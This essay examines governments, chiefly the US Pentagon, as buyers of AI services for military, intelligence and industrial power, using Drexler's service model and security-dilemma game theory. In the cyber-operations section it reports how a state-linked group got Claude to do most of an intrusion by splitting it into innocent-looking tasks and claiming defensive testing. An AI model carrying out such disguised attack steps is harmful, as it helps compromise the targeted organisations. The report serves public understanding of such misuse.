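# Governments as buyers of AI services in the pursuit of national power

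## What do governments ask AI services to do?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) for many of the same tasks as large firms, such as sorting documents, answering staff questions and predicting when machines will break down. Defence ministries, intelligence services and industrial-policy agencies also buy it to increase national power, meaning a state's capacity to get its way against other states by military, intelligence, economic or technological means. The best-documented buyer is the United States. Its Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) has signed agreements with most of the leading American AI companies since 2025. China, Britain and many other states run their own programmes. Citizens pay for these systems and are affected by them, but do not choose them and seldom see them.

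### Bounded services and the people who request them

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gave the fullest account of AI as a supplier of services. A service takes a request, performs a bounded task and stops. Developers were already deploying AI services such as translation, speech recognition and search, and Drexler argued that the same pattern could continue up to systems far more capable than people. Many other writers on advanced AI at the time pictured a single machine with a mind and a plan.

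Drexler's standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A very good translation system might draw on more history, psychology and chemistry than any human translator knows, but developers who train it for quality and efficiency direct all of that knowledge toward the passage it is translating. Drexler was answering a worry, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an agent with almost any open-ended goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help achieve nearly any goal. Drexler replied that intelligence alone does not create these subgoals, and that pursuing them would not help a system whose task ends in a second.

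He also applies this account to the development of new services. People request a service, and AI systems help to interpret the request, ask for clarification, propose and test designs, and monitor the result. Models of what people approve of can guide this work. The AI systems never supply the purpose, so his account seems to keep AI tied to human ends.

An AI service here means an AI system that performs a bounded task for whoever requests it and has no standing goals of its own. The requester is the person or institution that commissions the service and sets its objective, so the service pursues the ends of particular people, not of humanity in general. If the requester wants something that harms other people, a service that does what the requester asks will help to harm them.

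Drexler writes in his preface that the service model makes it easier to deal with what AI systems might choose to do, and draws attention to what humans might choose to do with them. He adds that power-seeking goals, which would only hinder a translation system, could be "hotly pursued by human organizations" that use AI services. States fit that description better than most organisations. He calls the services "neutral in their potential applications", and notes that a service to one person may be a threat to another, giving military security as one example.

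None of the book's forty sections is about governments as customers. It discusses strategic competition in two other contexts. The first is whether competition will force leaders to hand their decisions to machines. Drexler thinks that on battlefields, as in markets, AI's advantages in speed and quality can lead people to give it tactical control despite the risks. He expects people to keep control of strategy, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and a system able to make an excellent decision could also offer them several excellent options. He predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them. That may well be right, but the prediction is only about who decides, and it would hold even if a minister personally made every strategic choice to outdo a neighbouring country.

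The other route is world order. Defensive systems usually have some offensive use, so one state's preparations alarm others, which then prepare in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Drexler names it as a source of arms races. He proposes applying very capable AI to impartial security services that really are defensive, with surveillance and countermeasures strong enough to stop any attacker. His proposal sets aside what he calls "thorny, path-dependent questions" about human perceptions and objectives, though these play a large part in deciding what a defence ministry orders. He also grants that the transition would depend on whether the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors happen to align.

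In Drexler's medical example, where AI systems do biomedical research, the overseers include citizens' groups, regulatory agencies and legislatures. He treats their oversight as part of the task because law and institutional rules usually require it. Defence and intelligence requests also have overseers, but they are further removed from the work, and secrecy hides much of it from them.

### One request, followed from the voter to the software

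In a democracy, a request for an AI service comes at the end of a chain of delegation. Voters choose a legislature and, in a country like the United States, a president. The legislature writes laws and grants money, the executive sets priorities, an agency turns those priorities into a requirement, a contractor builds an AI system to meet it, and the system runs. Each link acts for the one before it and has to fill in any details that one left open.

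President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". That description omits Congress and the contractor, though the document states elsewhere that the contractor must not disable, degrade or modify a system in military use without prior approval.

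In an invented example, an intelligence office receives 50,000 names a week, has the staff to look into 200 of them, and wants software to rank the list. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon already does something similar with Americans' data. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether his department uses or plans to use AI to select US nationals for surveillance, and whether it runs AI on bulk location data bought from commercial sellers.

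Voters come first, but they have said almost nothing on the matter. Most want the state to protect them from foreign spies and also to leave them alone, and they have never voted on how to trade one for the other. Congress then passes authorizations, which set policy and programmes, and appropriations, which release the money. If the ranking tool appears in these laws at all, it is part of a larger line for analytic software, quite possibly in a classified annex. The President tells the agencies to adopt AI faster, as in the June memorandum.

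The office now turns the objective into a written requirement to rank names by the likelihood of a link to a foreign intelligence service. It also needs a measure of success, and the convenient one is the share of the top 200 names that analysts judge worth pursuing after reading the files. The contractor trains its software on old cases, so the software learns to find people who resemble those analysts looked into before, and it reproduces any blind spots and prejudices in those earlier choices. The finished system only scores each name and sorts the list.

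If 20 of the 50,000 people work for a foreign service and the software's top 200 include 15 of them, about one in 13 people on that list is a spy, compared with one in 2,500 among names picked at random. Everyone in the chain can report a success. But the other 185 people on that week's list have done nothing, and over a year there are more than 9,000 such cases. Whether the public should accept that in exchange for finding the spies is a judgement about the public's interests, which nobody asked the software to make. The office may have weighed it carefully, or each link in the chain may have assumed that another had. The software will also rank journalists if someone in the office enters a list of them next month.

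AI companies sometimes help shape the requests they fulfil. Contract papers indicate that the Pentagon expects AI companies to help shape how the armed forces use their products, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The news site The Intercept obtained the papers, more than 400 pages with heavy redactions, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

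Commercial language models also differ from the neutral service because their makers train them to refuse some requests. A military buyer may see that as a defect. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), a second article from the same lawsuit, describes a version of OpenAI's contract in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then retracted that within hours. The clause is decent evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide one.

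### Military requests

Maven, the best-known military AI service, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone video using software. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, runs on software from the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone footage and other reports on one map, marks possible targets, and helps staff match a target with a weapon and send the proposal to a commander. Each step is a bounded task of the kind Drexler had in mind. A military headquarters requests these tasks, and they may lead to a strike.

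General-purpose language models now run inside Maven as well. Until 2026, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's model Claude for its classified work. It then fell out with the company over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said the move to other suppliers was about 90% complete, with the Maven work finished months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael, who runs the policy, offered no measurements to support these claims.

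The Pentagon's orders to AI companies seem broad enough to cover almost any military task. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out several steps of a job by itself. The contract papers that Biddle describes commit the companies to prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses from "warfighting" to logistics.

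A January 2026 strategy is slightly more specific. It includes seven "pace-setting projects", which Andrew Mapes, a senior official at the CDAO, described in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Swarm Forge concerns teams of people and machines, and the CDAO has invited companies to bid for it. Agent Network would put AI agents into command systems such as Maven. Ender's Foundry covers simulation and testing, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into usable capabilities faster. Project Grant is about deterrence, which Mapes said should move from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Enterprise Agents and GenAI.mil are for office work.

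GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The ChatGPT version handles "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). More than 2 million people used the portal in one week that September, according to an official figure (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Pentagon officials describe about half a million of the portal's users as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

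Those counts are weak evidence of what users gain. One official told Vincent that staff were ordered to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, so some of the traffic comes from people following orders. Another said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where, in that official's experience, the portal did not let users build agents. But the Pentagon counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May. Access may differ between offices, or people may use the word "agent" for very different things.

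Much of the demand is for ordinary administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists predictive maintenance, logistics, planning support and the matching of personnel to jobs among the military's uses. In June, Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026) described officials using GenAI.mil to draft their reports to Congress. This is clerical work, but it is awkward because a legislature relies on such reports to check the agency that writes them.

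Governments also order autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The June 2026 memorandum required the Pentagon to issue an updated version.

European states ask for similar things on a smaller scale. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that the best-placed unit can strike. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in spring 2025.

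### Intelligence requests

Intelligence services have always collected more than their staff can read, and they most often ask AI services to help with the surplus. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 2026, announced that eight companies would put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated purposes are to "streamline data synthesis", improve situational awareness and support decisions. The only limit in the announcement is "lawful operational use". The companies supply different things. Nvidia mainly makes chips, for example, while Amazon and Oracle rent out computing. Reflection had still not publicly released a model two months after the announcement.

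Analysis starts to become surveillance when the data are about people in the government's own country. Warren points out that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing personal information about Americans. These datasets are too large for a person to read through, which for a long time gave Americans some practical protection. Software that can read all of the data removes that protection without any change in the law, and the government's request for this analysis may look like a routine order for data processing.

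Governments also ask AI services to help handle secrets. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage the classification of military information. The Pentagon argued that outdated procedures endanger its mission, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Classification determines what the public may learn, so the objective that officials give the software matters a great deal. Software trained mainly on past decisions to withhold information will probably favour withholding it too.

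Cyber operations show that restricting an AI service to narrow tasks gives little protection against misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators split the intrusion into small technical jobs and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Each job looked innocent enough on its own, and only the operators knew the overall purpose. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

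### Requests for industrial strength

States also use AI to get ahead in science and industry. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the supercomputers and data of the US national laboratories into one platform for training scientific models and running AI agents on research problems. The mission's subjects include fusion, new materials and biotechnology, and the order compares it with the Manhattan Project. The June 2026 memorandum adds high-security computing centres to run future AI systems for defence and intelligence.

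China has set AI targets for its whole economy. Its State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for uptake of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 in key fields, from research and manufacturing to public administration. China also orders AI for its armed forces, whose doctrine is that warfare will become what Chinese strategists call "intelligentized".

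Britain switched on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025 and plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Several governments also take stakes in technology firms, as the United States did with the chip maker Intel in 2025.

Industrial requests fit Drexler's model less well than the others. A government that builds a supercomputer orders computing capacity, but the researchers and companies that use the machine request the services. One user may design a vaccine and another a missile part. The state's aim shows mainly in who gets access and which results stay secret.

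### What the published sums measure

The amounts reported in this field are of several kinds. A ceiling is the most a government may pay under a contract. Money is committed when the government legally binds itself to pay it, and spent when the government pays it. A budget request is only what the executive asks the legislature to grant.

| Programme | Date | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
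| Awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | July 2025 | $200 million each | Ceiling |
| OpenAI's agreement, at signing | June 2025 | Just under $2 million | Committed |
| Maven Smart System (Palantir) | May 2025 | About $1.3 billion to 2029 | Ceiling |
| Eight companies on classified networks | May 2026 | None in the announcement | – |
| Pentagon's AI-related investments, fiscal 2027 | 2026 | $58.5 billion | Request |
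| British digital targeting web | June 2025 | More than £1 billion | Planned |
| Isambard-AI | July 2025 | £225 million | Public investment |

The two OpenAI figures belong to the same agreement. When the Pentagon announced it, the sum committed was about 1% of the $200 million ceiling. Later orders may or may not have brought the total much closer to that limit. Press accounts that call these "$200 million contracts" are accurate about the upper limit, but the figure doesn't show how much the government has paid.

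The four ceilings add up to $800 million, less than 1.5% of the $58.5 billion request for 2027. The Congressional Research Service describes that request as covering AI-enabled warfare and wider innovation in the department, which could include a good deal of hardware. The contracts with famous AI companies, which draw most of the attention, are therefore probably a small part of what the Pentagon hopes to spend on AI. There is no public figure for the agreements of May 2026, which cover the most capable models on the most secret networks.

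### Power, relative gain and welfare

Governments' requests differ in whether their value depends on absolute or relative gains. If a state's capability rises by *g* and its rival's by *h*, the state's absolute gain is *g* and its relative gain is *g* − *h*. For example, if two armies both buy software that cuts the time from spotting a target to firing on it from an hour to ten minutes, both make a large absolute gain in speed, but neither makes a relative gain.

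Asking whether a government would still want a service if every rival had the same one helps show which sort of gain it is after. It would still want predictive maintenance, since preventing truck breakdowns saves money whatever other armies do. The same is true of most of the medical and scientific uses at the national laboratories. Targeting software would lose most of its value. Lead-ranking software falls in between, because catching spies is useful even when the other side catches them too, but part of the value comes from staying ahead.

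American officials usually describe their purchases as a way to gain or keep an advantage over rivals. Doug Matty, the CDAO's head in 2025, spoke of keeping a strategic advantage over adversaries. The White House wants "technological overmatch against every adversary". Michael, in a remark that Warren quotes, wanted military personnel to "maintain an unfair advantage". These statements show what officials expect their audience to value. Because officials have reasons to talk this way to reporters and to Congress, the statements do not show that every order under these programmes is meant to gain an advantage over a rival.

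Citizens' welfare, unlike national power, is how well life goes for the people a state governs, which covers their safety, health, income and freedom, including freedom from abuse by their own government. Safety from foreign attack may depend on gaining power relative to other states, so national power can serve welfare, and sometimes nothing else can. But the two are measured separately, and an agency can report a rise in national power without anyone having looked at welfare. When the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026, he called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", as Graham reported. The word "unilateral" matters because the harm he had in mind comes from falling behind a rival that keeps going, and it would largely disappear if the rival slowed down too.

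## When does pursuing national power part from citizens' welfare?

A government can serve its citizens faithfully against a rival and still leave them worse off than if both governments had pursued less power. It can also pursue more power than its citizens would choose to pay for, because its officials care more about winning than the public does. Both problems increase the defence budget, so they are easy to confuse. A country can address the second by replacing its officials, but it needs its rival's cooperation to end the rivalry behind the first.

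### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named the security dilemma, the cycle in which one side's preparations alarm the others. He argues that it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, even if none of them wants conquest. Because no group ever feels entirely secure, the cycle has no natural end.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He observes that a householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows, which hinder only burglars, but states have few such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, the British saw Germany's new fleet as a threat to them and often overlooked that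 their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies.

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to the Seistan region, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would "have spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum's author favoured building, because the worst outcome was to be the only power without a railway. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which strongly biased his analysis.

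Two games help distinguish fear from greed. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and this is the result each of them likes best. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, so trust is not enough if they play only once. States in a Stag Hunt mainly need reassurance, while states in a Prisoner's Dilemma also need something that reduces the gain from cheating.

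Officials who don't understand the dilemma tend to make it worse. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet complaint about the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. He measures the advantage partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If attack is cheaper and the weapons look alike, a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor. States can protect themselves without alarming others when defence is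 cheaper and defensive weapons are recognisable. European leaders before 1914 believed that attack had a large advantage, so they armed quickly and planned to strike first. The war showed, with enormous loss of life, that trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars in the 1980s disagreed about how much states care about relative gains. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mostly want absolute gains, so international institutions that discourage cheating can get them to cooperate. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they misunderstood how the lack of a world government affects states. A state that has to fear for its survival must also ask who gains more from a deal, because its partner may later use the difference against it.

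He expressed this as a formula. If a deal raises a state's own capability by *g* and its partner's by *h*, the deal is worth *g* − *s*(*h* − *g*) to the state, where *s* measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose an agreement to share AI research raises one state's capability by 3 and its partner's by 5. The agreement is worth 3 to the first state if *s* = 0, 1 if *s* = 1, and −1 if *s* = 2. In the last case the state refuses the deal, even though it would have made the state stronger.

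The origin of *s* is less clear. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. The states in his model want absolute gains. But if they would lose little enough by fighting for war to be a real option, a partner that gains more now can use its advantage to defeat them later, so they start to guard their relative position. This version is more useful for judging AI purchases, because a new weapon or a treaty can change how much states would lose by fighting.

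The number of states matters too. In a world of ten similar states, one that accepts the research deal falls 2 behind its partner but moves 3 ahead of each of the other eight. Concern about relative gains discourages such deals most when there are only two serious competitors, and much of the writing on AI rivalry is about only the United States and China.

### A contest between two states

A small model shows how large the losses can be. Two states compete for a prize that is worth *V* = 100 to the citizens of either one, such as influence over a region, and they can divide it. One state spends *x* and the other spends *y*. The first state's share of the prize is

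x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where *r* measures how decisive extra spending is. With *r* = 1, a state that spends twice as much as its rival gets two thirds of the prize. With *r* = 2 it gets four fifths, and with *r* near zero the money hardly matters. If neither state spends anything, they split the prize equally.

Suppose for now that both governments serve their citizens faithfully. Each chooses its spending to make its share of the prize, minus what it spends, as large as possible, so it stops when one more unit of spending would bring in just one more unit of prize. For the first state that condition is

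V · r · x^(r−1) · y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = 1

The two states are alike, so they spend the same amount. Setting *x* = *y* reduces the condition to rV/(4x) = 1, so each state spends rV/4. With *r* = 1, each spends 25, receives half the prize and nets 25. With *r* = 2, each spends 50 and nets nothing. If neither had spent, each would have received the same half and netted 50. The formula holds for *r* up to 2. Above that, each state would be spending more than its half is worth and would do better to drop out, so no steady pair of spending levels exists.

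Each government can understand all this and still be right to spend. The table shows the net benefit to the first state's citizens when *r* = 1 and each side spends either 5 or 25.

| | Rival spends 5 | Rival spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First state spends 5 | 45 | 11.7 |
| First state spends 25 | 58.3 | 25 |

The first state's citizens are better off if their government spends 25, whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival's citizens, so both governments spend 25 and everyone nets 25 instead of 45. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is also the situation in the 1903 memorandum once the option missing from the memorandum is included.

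In the model, a state that cuts its spending first in the hope that its rival will follow ends up worse off, because the rival cuts only slightly. If the first state commits to spending 10, the rival's best response is to reduce its spending from 25 to about 21.6. The first state then nets about 21.6 and the rival nearly 47. No opening commitment gets the first state more than 25. These results support the Pentagon official's warning about "unilateral disarmament".

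### Officials who want to win more than citizens do

Defence officials may gain careers and prestige from a programme that taxpayers pay for, and their contractors gain revenue. Jervis notes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex leads a state to value arms for their own sake. Similarly, a 2023 TIME article on AI suggested that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors looking for fame and fortune might care a great deal.

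If officials in both states weigh gains *k* times as heavily as costs, they treat the prize as worth *kV*, and each state spends *krV*/4.

| *r* | Spending, *k* = 1 | Citizens' net, *k* = 1 | Spending, *k* = 2 | Citizens' net, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 75 | −25 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 | −50 |

With *r* = 1 and *k* = 2, citizens gain nothing on net, which is 50 less than if neither state had spent. Half of that shortfall is the cost of rivalry, which citizens bear even when each government serves them faithfully, because the two states' efforts cancel out. The other half is agency loss, which arises because the officials acting for citizens want something else or escape their control. The officials may notice no problem, because by their own weighting they have won something worth 100 and paid 50 for it.

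A country can reduce agency loss through reform even if its rival does not. If voters replace their officials with faithful ones while the rival keeps officials with *k* = 2, the reformed state spends about 22 and the rival about 44. The reformed state's citizens go from netting 0 to netting about 11. Elections, audits and courts work within one country, so they can bring this improvement without foreign agreement. The rival's citizens gain twice as much, going from 0 to about 22, but voters in the reformed state have little reason to count that gain.

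In the model, a faithful government facing a hawkish one backs down slightly, cutting its spending from 25 to about 22. This is one defence of hawkish officials, but they spend so much to get this result that their own citizens net 22, compared with 25 under faithful officials. The other country's citizens, who can't vote the hawkish government out, bear most of the damage, as their net benefit falls from 25 to 11.

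Even with perfect elections in both countries, *k* would only fall to 1, and each side would still spend 25. Reducing that spending further requires a change that affects both states. Jervis argues that inspections can help because they warn each side of coming danger, although they can't guarantee the other's future intentions. States can also break a large deal into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Defences that can't easily support an attack would lower *r*. Voters who want negotiation can choose leaders who will negotiate, but they can't decide whether the other state signs.

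AI makes some of these remedies harder to use. Military and civilian AI systems often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this argument in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about rivalry over AI that could match people at most tasks. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable.

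Buying only defensive systems may not reassure a rival either. When defence has the advantage, even states with hostile plans have reason to buy defensive systems. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that a peaceful state must then make large concessions to prove its motives. It can prove them safely only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

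### Does AI make spending more decisive?

If AI raises *r*, rivalry does more harm even to citizens with faithful governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could raise *r* a great deal. Very capable AI would speed up all later military research, so a lead in AI could become a lead in everything else. One kind of advantage would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would upset deterrence too. They compare a state with sole control of such AI to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and expect rivals to threaten sabotage against any project that comes close to that control. They also think a hurried race endangers every state, because any one of them might lose control of its AI.

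The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without realistic testing, against an opponent who can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep systems off networks. He also sees no reliably perfect defence against nuclear attack. So even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, *r* stays low where national survival is at stake, though it could be high in trade, spying or smaller wars.

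Much of this disagreement is about submarines. Jervis used them as an example of weapons that calm an arms race, because one side's submarine-based missiles are poorly suited to destroying the other's submarines, so neither side has to match the other's numbers. This works only while submarines stay hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean" among the breakthroughs AI might bring. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. In that scenario, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines went on its first deployment, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

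That scenario is a possibility, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues treat both the chance of a decisive advantage and how quickly rivals would catch up as open questions. The two are connected, because a six-month lead matters little if the rival then draws level, but may matter a great deal if the leader can use it to gain something lasting, or to move further ahead by having AI improve AI.

Armed forces also have to integrate the AI they buy into their operations. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well they do this. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects AI to reorder what determines military power, but thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. Both points suggest that spending on software alone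 is less decisive than a laboratory demonstration might imply.

Governments act on what they believe *r* to be. Suppose that both states think *r* is 2 when it is really 1. Each spends 50, they split the prize equally, and their citizens net nothing, having paid for a decisive technology that never arrives. Mistaken beliefs did similar damage before 1914. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack preventively if it fears that a rival is close to a disarming capability, even if that capability is a fantasy. Companies that sell AI to governments and agencies that want bigger budgets both benefit when officials overestimate *r*, so honest mistakes may be hard to distinguish from agency loss.

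Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that most of the danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that fast competition leads companies and states to neglect safety, with consequences that grow as the systems improve. Kreps's argument seems to depend on openness, which governments in a race have strong reasons to avoid.

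On present evidence, *r* probably varies a good deal by task. An army loses very little if its rival has better software for personnel records. A small lead might matter much more in cyber operations or hunting submarines, which are also the areas outsiders know least about.

### The case for competing

*V* stands for whatever the outcome is worth to citizens, so it includes the welfare they get from being protected from attack. If a country's survival is at stake, *V* might be 1,000. With *r* = 1, each faithful government would then spend 250 and net 250, while one that refused to spend would lose everything to its rival. This defence spending is worthwhile given what the rival is doing, but the two efforts still cancel out, and both publics would be better off under an agreement to spend less, if both sides kept it.

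Deterrence is harder to fit in because the model does not include war. In the earlier table, each side spends either 5 or 25, so heavy spending by both costs each public 20 more than light spending by both. If a war would cost each side 200, both publics come out ahead when heavy spending lowers the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. If heavy spending instead alarms each side and makes war more likely, the race costs more than the table shows. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose both how much to arm and whether to attack.

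An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), describes a change in how scholars explain war. They used to ask what the winner gained by fighting. Now many start from the fact that war harms both sides so much that some bargain must suit both better, and ask why they failed to reach one. On this view, arms help keep the peace when they make the likely result of a war clearer, and secret AI capabilities could easily make it less clear. Experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also feared that AI would reduce the political damage leaders suffer from going to war. A leader who expects little damage from a war has less reason to accept a bargain.

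Deterrence also doesn't always require an advantage. A state that can survive a nuclear strike and retaliate can decide how much destruction is enough to deter, whatever the size of its rival's force. Jervis takes seriously the objections that allies may see a smaller arsenal as weakness and that a rival with more missiles might win a slow war of limited strikes. He replies that both depend heavily on what leaders believe, and that American statements could change those beliefs. If he is right, deterrence gives a government good reason to buy AI that protects its communications and retaliatory forces, but much weaker reason to pursue "overmatch" without limit.

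Losing to a harsher rival may also hurt citizens more than the race does. Suppose the first state's citizens also lose one unit of freedom or safety for each unit of the prize the rival takes. Losing the whole prize would then leave them at −100. Their government has twice as much at stake as the rival, so with *r* = 1 it spends about 44 against the rival's 22 and wins two thirds of the prize. Its citizens end up at −11, which is slightly worse than the 0 they would get if neither side spent, but far better than surrender. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for an insecure Germany, and that it "helped destroy Europe".

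The threatened government in this example spends the same amount as a government with ordinary stakes and officials with *k* = 2 would spend against the same rival. Spending in the model depends on *k*, *r* and *V* multiplied together, so outsiders can't tell from the size of an AI contract which of the three is large. Hawkish officials will say that they face a harsh rival, and many of them will believe it. To judge whether they are right, the public would need to know their reasons as well as their budgets.

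### Drexler's case for sharing a much larger total

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is optimistic for a different reason. He expects AI services to expand productive capacity so much that fighting over shares would look foolish. The argument is named after the Pareto improvement, an economic term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. He illustrates it by comparing 50% growth with thousandfold growth, assuming that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same.

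If total wealth grows enough, even a very unequal division can leave everyone much richer. Suppose two parties each start with half a unit of wealth, and one takes 90% of the total after it grows. If the total grows by 50%, the other party is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the other party has 100 units, two hundred times its starting amount.

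Measuring gains on a logarithmic scale doesn't by itself remove a party's temptation to take a larger share. Going from 50% to 90% of the total multiplies its holdings by 1.8, which is worth the same on that scale however large the total is. Drexler accepts this in a written version, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He relies instead on how the choice looks from the starting point, where doubling an ordinary income matters more to most people than doubling a fortune.

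He also stresses risk, which strengthens the argument. Suppose a party can take a fair half of the total for certain or try to take 90%, and a failed attempt leaves it where it started. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success exceeds 41%. If the total grows a thousandfold, the chance must exceed 92%. If failure could mean war, the chance must be higher still. Deep uncertainty about AI makes such confidence hard to justify. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), also by him, similarly argues that pursuing global dominance is risky.

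Abundance can make a state less tempted to dominate its rival without making it safer to trust that rival. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler gives each of two great powers a payoff of 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, either could get 100 or −100. Taken at face value, these payoffs still describe a Prisoner's Dilemma. A state gains only 5 by seeking domination over a cooperative rival, but it loses nearly everything if it cooperates and its rival does not.

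Drexler again proposes AI-built defences, now with verification strong enough for states to distinguish them from offensive forces. This would move the world towards the safest of the conditions Jervis described. Drexler thinks states overlook the option because they don't realise it is feasible, their military institutions exist to win, and they fear exploitation. A government that recognises the option could press its rival towards a deal that benefits both, mostly by warning of the dangers of the race. Defence contractors and agencies would still have plenty of work building the defences, which might soften opposition from officials who profit from rivalry.

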